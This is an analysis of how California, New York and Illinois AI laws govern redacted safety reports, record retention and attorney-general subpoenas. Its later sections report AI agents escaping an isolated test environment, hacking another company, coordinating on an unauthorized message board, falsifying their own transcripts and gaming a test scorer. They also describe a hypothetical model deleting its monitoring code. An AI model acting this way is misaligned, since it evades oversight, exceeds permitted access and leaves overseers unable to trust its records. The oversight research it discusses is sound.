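The first review shows how an outsider can improve a redacted report without exposing its secrets. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how the models differed between generations. METR confirmed that the public version marked every removal where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact. The reviewers also identified the removals that mattered to their conclusions, which were estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the figures should stay secret but asked Anthropic to summarize what it had withheld, and Anthropic did. The reviewers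 could not directly verify the computing estimates.

In the Opus 4.6 report, METR found that Anthropic had labelled four redactions "intellectual property protection", although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Under SB 53, this distinction could decide whether a redaction was legal, because commercial sensitivity alone is not a permitted ground. The passage might still have qualified as a trade secret under a broad definition. Readers of the public version could not have spotted the wrong label, and nothing in the statute would have revealed it.

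The reviewers' questions revealed more than the redacted text did. For the first review, they asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic had not redacted this information, because it apparently hadn't known it.

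The staff survey is a similar case. The February risk report repeated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five participants had first answered otherwise, and Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of them never directly gave a new answer. The reviewers concluded that the published claim was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. That section of the report contained no redactions, so checking only the redactions would have missed the error.

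### Who decides when an outsider reads the full text

All of this access was voluntary, and Anthropic's policy requires it only in narrow circumstances. The company must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research *and* the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company's conclusions. This is a sensible test, and better than anything in SB 53, which doesn't account for how much a redaction matters. However, the people who apply it are the company's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review itself, and it must approve the choice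 of reviewers.

Under the policy, Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much. That makes it harder to hide a bad result, though these reviewers aren't independent of the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the transparency the risk reports add but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

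A wider exercise in early 2026 involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models and substantial non-public information. This time the companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Because the report did not mark every removal, readers got less than SB 53 would give them. They had the reviewers' statement that nothing else important was missing, but could not check it.

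Any company could have silently left the exercise before approving its information for release, and METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A state official would not depend on a developer's goodwill in the same way.

### Should developers judge their own redactions?

The case for letting companies decide what to redact is stronger than it may look. The reviewers of the two sabotage reports read everything that Anthropic had blacked out and mostly agreed with its decisions. They thought some of the removed details would plausibly have helped competitors, and they accepted public safety as part of the reason for another removal. An official who had to approve every redaction would need considerable technical knowledge, might delay publication, and would hold a collection of secrets that would attract thieves. Strict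 control could also backfire by giving companies one more reason to omit a passage instead of redacting it.

But those reports come from a company that invited the reviewers in, so they reveal little about how a more secretive developer would use the same freedom. A company with weak evidence has the most to gain from judging its own exemptions, and the public can't distinguish its redactions from anyone else's. The mislabelled passage is a small example of the errors that go unnoticed when nobody outside the company reads the text. Checking even a random sample of redactions would give companies some reason to be careful, and would take much less work than approving them all.

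Such checks would still miss anything a company had left out. While answering questions about Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had looked over the unscanned tasks by hand, which largely reassured the reviewers. If SB 53's retention duty applied to the Opus 4.6 risk report, Anthropic would have to keep the five redacted passages, which had little influence on the reviewers' conclusions, but could delete the record of the failed scans.

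## How an attorney general obtains the records

A state official can obtain a developer's private safety records in two ways. The AI law itself may entitle the official to a particular document on request. Otherwise, the official can use a general power to investigate businesses, usually by issuing a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, officials have to rely on subpoenas for almost all of these records. An attorney general can use a subpoena to demand far more than a right to request particular documents would cover, but a company has more room to resist.

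### An access clause compared with a subpoena

New York's original RAISE Act required a large developer to show the attorney general and the homeland security division its safety and security protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The attorney general didn't have to give a reason. A company could redact trade secrets from the protocol it published, but not from the copy it showed the state. Refusing a request would have violated the act, and in AGORA's copy of the text, the attorney general could then sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and ask a court to order compliance.

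California's attorney general has to rely on a power that the head of every state department has. Under Justia's *California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007), a department head may investigate any subject within the department's jurisdiction, subpoena relevant documents and send written questions. If the head subpoenas a company's testimony, the company must choose and send the people who know most about the topic. Public.Law's current copy, *Government Code section 11181*, has the same wording on documents.

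In the invented biology test, New York's access clause would have given the attorney general the protocol, which might not have included the redacted score of 31 against a threshold of 30. California's attorney general can ask for the redacted sentence, the 40 questions, the model's answers, and any emails in which staff discussed whether to publish the result. Testimony may be more useful than any of these. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it learned more from asking questions than from reading the redacted passages.

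A company that ignores a California subpoena faces no penalty until the state has gone to court and won an order, but under the access clause the refusal itself would have been a violation.

### What each law leaves open

| Law | Access clause | General power | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Government Code section 11180 and following | The subject must fall within the department's jurisdiction |
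| New York RAISE Act, amended | None | Executive Law section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report only, with redactions | Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices |

All three AI laws state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so dropping the access clause left the attorneys general with whatever powers they already had. California's existing power is the best suited to obtaining the records, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and that puts compliance with the law clearly within the Department of Justice's jurisdiction.

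New York's section 63(12) lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and issue subpoenas while preparing the case. Breaking another statute can count as illegality. The section defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single false sentence in a transparency report on a public website could qualify.

The Illinois consumer fraud law lets the attorney general demand documents and sworn answers, but it covers deceptive and unfair practices in commerce, and SB 315 doesn't make a violation of its own rules consumer fraud. To use these powers, the attorney general would therefore have to argue that the company's claim about biological risk could mislead its customers. That kind of argument seems manageable for a false safety claim but much harder for a framework that omits a required topic.

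New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services won't fill the gap left by the access clause, at least at first. The amended act sends the office only incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, and the office need only *consider* passing those on to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) instead describes the office as receiving developers' safety reports in place of the attorney general. The act lets the office add reporting duties by rule but doesn't let it demand a developer's files, though Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

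New York and Illinois also require each large frontier developer to name a contact person responsible for receiving official inquiries about the act, but neither act requires the developer to answer those inquiries with documents.

### From the first letter to the documents

An investigation usually starts with a letter asking the company to cooperate. The company can choose what to send, so the letter may produce little, but it can help protect any test logs the company hasn't already deleted. Although SB 53 doesn't require a company to keep these logs, deliberately destroying them can be a crime under California's penal code once the company knows that investigators are about to ask for them.

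If cooperation fails, the attorney general issues a subpoena and the company's lawyers look for objections. They have several to choose from, of very different strength:

- Breadth. A demand for "all documents about biological risk" could take in years of messages. The two sides usually bargain over dates, search terms and whose files to search, which can take weeks even when nobody is stalling.
- Attorney–client privilege. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A test result doesn't become privileged because somebody emailed it to a lawyer, but a company could have its lawyers commission sensitive tests and then argue that the reports were legal advice. In California, a judge generally can't read the disputed document to decide whether the privilege applies.
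- Trade secrets. California's evidence rules let an owner withhold a trade secret only if doing so won't conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. If the redacted score shows that a published claim was false, the objection is weak. A judge would more likely order the company to produce the record under a protective order, which restricts who may read it and what they may do with it.
- Federal secrecy. If a company tested its model with a federal agency, some of the results may be classified, and a state subpoena can't override that. New York's access clause had the same exception.

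A company can redact its published report to protect public safety, but public safety isn't a privilege that lets it withhold the records from the state. The company could raise that concern only to argue for a strict protective order.

In California, a company can object to a subpoena and withhold the documents without going to court. To enforce the subpoena, the department must petition a court, as Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187* confirms. Under the Government Code, a court can decide whether the objection is valid only in that case. The judge orders the company to explain itself and, if the subpoena was properly issued, then orders it to comply. Disobeying the order to comply is contempt of court. In New York, the company may have to go to court itself, first asking the attorney general to withdraw or narrow the subpoena and then asking a judge to quash it.

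The California Supreme Court case *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) gives some idea of the possible delay. On 14 December 1960, a deputy attorney general investigating the concrete block industry for antitrust violations subpoenaed documents from a manufacturer, Rocklite Products. The company ignored the subpoena, then ignored a judge's orders to explain itself on 20 December and to produce the documents on 4 January. The judge fined it $500 for contempt and ordered four of its officers to jail until it complied.

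The officers appealed to the state's highest court, which held in August 1961 that the attorney general was entitled to demand the documents. But the court annulled the contempt order because the papers the state served on employees lacked a required notice that they were accepting them on the company's behalf. More than eight months after the subpoena, the attorney general had won on every important question of law but still had no enforceable order. Frontier developers, which have better lawyers than Rocklite had, could cause similar delays.

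A subpoena also can't recover a file that the company deleted before anyone asked for it. All three laws list the violations that carry a civil penalty, and none of the lists includes failing to retain redacted information. The lists do refer to a "compliant document", and an attorney general could argue that a redacted report isn't compliant unless the company has kept the redacted text. That argument might work, but nobody has tested it. New York's original act penalized any breach of its transparency section, including the retention duties.

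### Whether an official needs a suspicion

California's attorney general does not need to suspect a violation before demanding records. The leading federal constitutional case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain practices, and later demanded detailed reports on their compliance. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The US Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that they were right, but upheld the demand anyway. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

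The Court required that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The California Supreme Court adopted the same test in *Brovelli* for the state attorney general, and held that he didn't need to charge anyone or open a formal hearing first.

A demand for the records of the biology test would pass easily because the attorney general enforces the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, the demand covers one test of one model, and the score bears directly on whether the published claim was true. A judge would probably reject or narrow a demand for every safety record the company has ever made.

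California's attorney general could therefore pick transparency reports at random and ask for the evidence behind them. Doing this routinely would take staff and time, but it wouldn't take a new law to authorize the demands for documents. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to conduct such reviews.

New York's courts require slightly more. In *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973), the state's highest court held that an official who issues a subpoena must show authority, relevance and some basis for the investigation. A discrepancy between two of a company's published documents might be enough of a basis, but choosing a report at random might not. Illinois is closer to California, because its consumer fraud law lets the attorney general investigate whenever they believe it is in the public interest.

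### Self-incrimination and the right to object first

A developer can't use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to withhold a damaging test result. As *Brovelli* explains, a corporation has no such privilege, and an employee who holds its records can't refuse to produce them on that ground either.

*Shapiro v. United States* (1948) also denies individuals the privilege against self-incrimination for some records. Wartime price controls required a fruit wholesaler to keep his sales records and let officials inspect them. The government subpoenaed the records and used them to convict him of illegal sales, despite his claim of privilege. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, reasoning that the records had a public character because the law required him to keep them. Lawyers call this the required-records doctrine. Later cases limited it to regulatory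 schemes that cover records a business would customarily keep.

The doctrine matters less for AI test records than its name suggests, because nearly every frontier developer is a company and the state wouldn't need it against a company. If an individual trained a frontier model, *Shapiro* would help the state obtain only the records that SB 53 requires the developer to keep, which include the redacted sentence but not the questions and logs. The individual could also point out that SB 53 provides only for storing records, while the wartime law also provided for inspecting them.

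*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more of a constraint. A city ordinance made hotels keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, again by five votes to four, because it gave the hotelier no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before he had to comply. The city had to offer that chance, but it didn't have to hold a hearing for every demand. The Court left the record-keeping rule alone and suggested that the police could use administrative subpoenas instead.

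The Court named only four "closely regulated" industries that are exempt from this requirement: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. An attorney general would struggle to show that AI development belongs on that list, because little law applied to it until recently.

California's subpoena procedure satisfies *Patel* because the company can refuse and be heard by a judge before it risks contempt. New York's original access clause was more open to challenge because it contained no procedure for objecting, and a developer that refused risked a penalty of up to $10 million if a judge later disagreed. The state could have argued that requesting one document by letter is very different from the police inspections of hotel records in *Patel*, and a court might have upheld the clause by reading into it a right to object before complying. A legislature reviving the clause could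 avoid the question by writing that right into the text.

### What happens to the documents afterwards

Developers worry that secrets they give the state will reach competitors or the press. SB 53 only partly addresses this concern. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the exemption from public-records requests covers critical safety incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by employees. The exemption doesn't mention redacted text or test records that the attorney general obtains by subpoena.

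California's public-records law has a general exemption for the attorney general's investigation files. The state's Government Code also makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to disclose private business information obtained by subpoena, and disqualifies the offender from acting in any official capacity in the department.

The secrecy has two main exceptions. The department may share what it finds with other prosecutors and enforcement agencies, including those of other states and the federal government, if they agree to keep it confidential, so one California subpoena could supply evidence to New York and Illinois. The department may also present the information in court, where files are normally public. The company would then have to persuade a judge to seal the sensitive parts.

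In New York, the amended act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and any report that the new office passes to another agency from public disclosure. Those exemptions don't cover documents that the attorney general subpoenas, so their confidentiality depends on the state's general rules for trade secrets and law enforcement files. The original act gave officials the protocol but had no confidentiality clause of its own. Illinois has the longest list of exemptions, which includes unredacted audit reports and even the auditor's notes if the state obtains them, but not redacted passages or test logs that come straight from the company.

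### Are these powers too broad?

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the original New York bill while it awaited the governor's signature. The libertarian think tank argued that the bill let the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk", without metrics or probability thresholds, and that this bypassed both the legislature and the voters. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that generally supports regulation, who had called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

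One answer to the complaint about discretion is that the attorney general could not have imposed a penalty alone and would have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, had defended it on other grounds. He argued that major companies already promised to write safety plans, but no law required the plans to be reasonable or the companies to follow them. He added that the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

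The objection no longer applies, because the amendment removed the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. It was also a weak argument against the access clause, which covered only one document that every large developer had to write anyway.

The worry about discretion applies better to the general powers that remain. Attorneys general are elected in all three states, and *Morton Salt* sets a low bar for enforcing their demands. An ambitious or hostile one could overwhelm a company with demands, and the company would have to pay its lawyers even if it had done nothing wrong. In California, district attorneys could add their own demands, because they have the same kind of subpoena power when they investigate unfair competition, according to a legal opinion from the state's Department of Justice. Judges can narrow an excessive demand, and officials must keep what they receive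 confidential, but neither protection reimburses the company's costs. A developer that fears fishing expeditions might reasonably prefer an access clause limited to named documents if it replaced the subpoena power, but New York's original act would have subjected the developer to both.

### Demands made so far

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have demanded records under any of these three laws. Only SB 53 is in force, and it has no access clause. However, state officials have used their general powers to subpoena OpenAI at least twice in 2026.

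A coalition of state attorneys general served the first of these on OpenAI in June. According to the Wall Street Journal, which Goddard (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, the coalition asked for documents on advertising, health data, children and older users, OpenAI's models, and the models' tendency to flatter people. The inquiry was mostly about consumer protection, but its requests about models and company policies might also yield some safety records.

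In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated safety-testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about this and other cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions neither SB 53 nor the statute behind the subpoena. *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News the company looked forward to providing information.

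Seven weeks later, Bonta sued. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. His office also claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but didn't answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and had published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has ruled on these claims.

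If the complaint is accurate, even the documents the state subpoenaed were redacted. New York's original act prevented this for the protocol by allowing only redactions that federal law required. A subpoena has no such limit, so the state has to contest each redaction, and a company can benefit from the delay.

The lawsuit may now be the faster way to get the records, because both sides in a civil case can demand evidence from each other under a judge's supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and doesn't mention SB 53. The remedies may explain the choice of claims, because Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging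 Face Hack* (2026), while SB 53 offers only civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to skip the records stage. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that he asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight.

### Who would read the records

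Lawyers can write a subpoena, but they may not be able to tell whether the answer is complete. Comparing a reported number with a limit takes no expertise, but judging whether the company really disabled the model's refusals for a test, or gave the model enough attempts at each question, takes someone who has run such tests.

Little is publicly known about how many people of that kind the three attorneys general employ. New York's has a bureau for internet and technology cases and a department of data analysts. That helps, but analyzing data is a different job from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The AI laws do little to fund such staff. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their acts, but that money goes to New York's new office and Illinois's emergency management agency. The Illinois attorney general gets penalties paid into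 a fund, but only after winning a case.

California's Government Code allows other state and federal agencies to assist an investigation and see its documents if they agree to keep them confidential, but it doesn't mention private experts. The attorney general could presumably hire a consultant to work under the office's direction. But because unlawful disclosure is a crime, a cautious official might hesitate to send a developer's test records to an outside group such as METR.

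## What the kept records can and cannot prove

Even if the attorney general has the file and has hired someone who can interpret it, how much the file proves depends on which public statement is in doubt. A log can show whether a company ran a test without showing whether the company was right to call the model safe.

### Four public statements and the records behind them

The table lists four claims a developer might make about the invented biology test and its safeguards. The last column covers SB 53, but the answers would be the same under the redaction clauses in New York and Illinois.

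| Public statement | Records that would confirm or refute it | Must the company keep them under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model for biological risk before release." | Dated test logs; an identifier for the exact version tested; the release log | No |
| "It answered 28 of 40 questions correctly." | Every prompt and answer; the answer key and scoring code; the number of attempts allowed; any tools the model had | No, except a figure that the company redacted from a published document |
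| "It is below our threshold for biological risk." | All the records above; the framework in force that day; minutes and messages about the decision | Only redacted text |
| "A filter blocks dangerous biology questions." | Configuration history; records of when the filter was on, and for which users; samples of what it blocked and what it let through | No |

A clause in New York's original act would have required most of the records for the second claim, but the legislature repealed it before it had any practical effect.

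The version identifier in a test log is easy to overlook. A developer may test several versions of a model in the weeks before a launch and keep training it between tests, so a log without an identifier proves only that the company tested some version, perhaps a weaker one than it released. To identify a version, the company can compute a short code from the file of model weights. The code changes if any number in the file changes, and it takes almost no space to store.

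Under SB 53, a missing test log proves very little. The law doesn't require companies to keep these logs, so a company without one may have run the test and legally deleted the log, or may never have run the test. If the law did require companies to keep them, a missing log would be a violation even if the company had run the test.

The EU's code of practice offers a partial remedy. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that companies that sign the code are expected to report evaluation results for the model "fully elicited", meaning tested in a way that brings out everything it can do. Once a company has reported a result to the AI Office, a second copy exists that the company can't delete. That would help with the second claim in the table and somewhat with the third, but not much with the filter, whose settings may change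 every week after the report goes in.

### One claim, checked against the file

In the invented example, the company claimed that its model was below the threshold for biological risk. The attorney general subpoenas the file and receives the text of the redacted sentence, which is all that SB 53 requires the company to keep. The sentence gives a score of 31 out of 40 and a threshold of 30, so the claim looks false.

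The company says that one of its biologists found after the test that the answer key was wrong for two questions. By its account, the model had given the same wrong answers, so its true score was 29, and somebody forgot to correct the sentence before publication. If this is true, the public claim was accurate. Even if the biologist was mistaken, the good-faith exemption might still protect the company.

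The redacted sentence can't settle the matter, but other records could:

- With the model's 40 answers and both versions of the key, an outside biologist could mark the test again.
- The edit history of the key would give the date of the correction. A change made a week before publication supports the company's story, and a change made a week after the subpoena arrived undermines it.
- The biologist's notes would reveal which questions she rechecked. If she looked only at the 31 that the model had got right, the score could only go down. The key may also have been wrong for some of the other nine.
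- The version identifier would tell the investigator whether the company had tested the model it released.
- Minutes and messages might record an objection, or a manager asking staff to find a reason to lower the score.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep any of these, although a judge might distrust a company that can't document its own excuse.

If the redacted sentence had given a score of 28, an investigator would probably have closed the file because the number matches the claim. That could be a mistake, because the score depends heavily on how many attempts the company allowed. A model that gets a question right half the time on one attempt will get it right seven times out of eight if the best of three attempts counts. On 40 such questions, it would score about 20 with one attempt and 35 with three. If the company promised three attempts in its framework but its staff allowed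 only one, the 28 would be recorded accurately but would come from a different test than the one promised.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed real example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests. OpenAI let outside investigators study the records within weeks. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

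They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also received a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data.

OpenAI set fairly tight terms for the investigation. The company and METR agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. In return, METR could describe the terms publicly and state whether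 anything important was missing. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also admitted that some of its judgment calls in drafting the report were influenced by worry that companies might not invite outsiders in again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the federal board that investigates air crashes.

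Still, the investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts without legal power to demand them. California's attorney general had that power, but said he received public information and redacted copies.

#### What the records established

About 1,200 agents were in contact through the message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in learning how the test would score them. An AI model classified these agents, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

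Only the activity records showed the main finding, which was that the isolation of OpenAI's agents had failed. OpenAI's settings presumably reflected its intention to isolate them, so a settings file would not have shown the failure. A company that wants to prove that a safeguard was in place therefore needs both kinds of record.

The transcripts also cast doubt on what scores from these tests would mean. The people who built the tests estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, so a model that solved every solvable task would score only 60–70%. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 75%, no model could have reached it by solving the tasks as intended. But the agents had found a way to produce valid answers without solving the tasks, and METR understood that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. Someone with only the final scores could not have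 known whether a low score was due to a weak model or a broken test, or whether a high score was due to skill or cheating.

#### How the investigators checked that the file was complete

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript. A more careful search by OpenAI later raised the number to six. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

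OpenAI then handed over 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could follow. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything in the first batch. But the investigators could measure the gap only because they had a second record, the message board, to compare with the transcripts. An attorney general who received only the 285 transcripts might have taken them for the complete record. The fuller set also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

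#### What they could not establish

The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot. But they couldn't rule out that an agent had altered a log and hidden the evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights on a system running the board's software.

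Some evidence was lost before anyone knew it would matter. On 6 July, after discovering that agents were misusing one of its internal systems, OpenAI replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date. For the rest of that earlier period, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

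The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. The investigators had to estimate those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

The volume of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read even a one-million-token transcript (about 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

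These conditions were close to ideal because the records were less than six weeks old, the staff who understood them were nearby, and the company was cooperating. An official who opened a file in its fifth year would have none of these advantages.

### The reasons behind an action

Logs are better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it, and the reason can determine how serious an incident was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The log of the deletion could look the same whether the model was confused and trying to make a program run faster or meant to escape monitoring. If it was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer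 would need much stronger and more expensive measures.

A chain of thought may help explain a model's behavior, but it doesn't always include the real reasons. To test an explanation, investigators need to change the situation and see what the model does. In the post's example, they could run the same task with no speed problem to solve and check whether the model still deletes the code.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a thorough investigation requires. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. In the Hugging Face case, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but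 it couldn't run the main model, and the training data was outside the agreed scope.

### Repeating a test years later

Rerunning a test to fill gaps or settle disputes in the old records may be impossible, because companies retire models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable within weeks. OpenAI told METR that after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

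Even if the model survives, its test environment will probably have changed. A multiple-choice test needs little more than the questions, but a test of an agent also depends on the programs the agent can use, the websites it can reach and the time it has. If a website has closed or a program has been updated, the agent faces a different task. To repeat the original test, an investigator would need a working copy of the whole environment, which is much harder to preserve than a log.

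Chance makes the result harder to interpret. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Suppose the model in the biology test has a 77.5% chance of answering each question correctly, which is the rate that a score of 31 out of 40 suggests. If its answers are independent, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of

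√(40 × 0.775 × 0.225) ≈ 2.6 questions.

An honest repeat of the test would then produce a score of 29 or lower, below the threshold, about 28% of the time. A second score of 29 would therefore be weak evidence against the first. The investigator could reduce the standard error to about half a question by averaging 25 runs. If the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, its scores will vary less than these figures imply. Switching off the deliberate randomness helps but may not remove all the variation, because small rounding differences between computers can still change a word and everything after it.

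By the same arithmetic, a dishonest company that runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score has a 62% chance of being able to publish a score of 29 or lower. Each score would be genuine, and the log of the chosen run would confirm the published one. An investigator could notice the selection only if the company had kept the logs of every run.

Leaked questions can also make a later test less reliable, but only in some cases. Once test questions and answers appear online, developers may accidentally include them in training data, and later models may memorize the answers. This doesn't affect the original model, whose training is over. But if the original is gone and the investigator tests a successor instead, a high score could reflect memory rather than skill. A model that can search the internet during the test may also find the answers without having trained on them. In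 the Hugging Face case, the agents read the published paper about their own test.

Investigators also have to keep records of their own methods. METR could not repeat some of its early analyses on the full set of transcripts. Its methods appendix mentions "some other sweeps we no longer recall", which the team had run less than a month earlier.

### Keeping the model itself

None of the five state texts lists model weights among the records a company must keep. AGORA's copy of SB 53 mentions weights mainly in connection with theft and tampering, and under it a developer may delete a model the day after withdrawing it.

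The missing weights are in one respect a bigger gap than the missing test logs, because a log records only the answers to questions somebody asked at the time. With the weights, an investigator could run new tests, including tests for dangers nobody had thought of when the company released the model. The investigator would also need the software that runs the model, the company's standing instructions to it, and any filters. For the Hugging Face tests, for example, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking, so someone who later tested the public version would be studying a considerably more cautious system.

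Some developers keep old models voluntarily. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of later models that it uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. That would outlast any of the statutory periods unless Anthropic closed first. But the promise doesn't entitle an attorney general to run the models, and Anthropic can withdraw it because it is voluntary. Even a preserved model may be inaccessible. The main model in the July attack presumably still exists, but it was of no use to the investigators because OpenAI had encrypted it.

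A company of this size can store every model cheaply, but a retired model with dangerous abilities remains worth stealing, so the company must guard it for as long as it exists. OpenAI's decision to lock its model away was sensible on security grounds. A law could require companies to keep the weights encrypted and offline, and to make them available for supervised tests if a court ordered it. If anyone can download a model's weights, investigators could repeat a test without asking the developer for the model.

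### No duty to preserve incident evidence

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the three state laws don't require a company to keep its records after a serious incident. The laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

The text of SB 53 supports him. According to AGORA, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may send a corrected report but doesn't have to. The five-year retention clause doesn't apply to these reports because developers don't have to publish them. A developer could submit a paragraph about an incident and then delete the transcripts, as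 long as it didn't expect an investigation.

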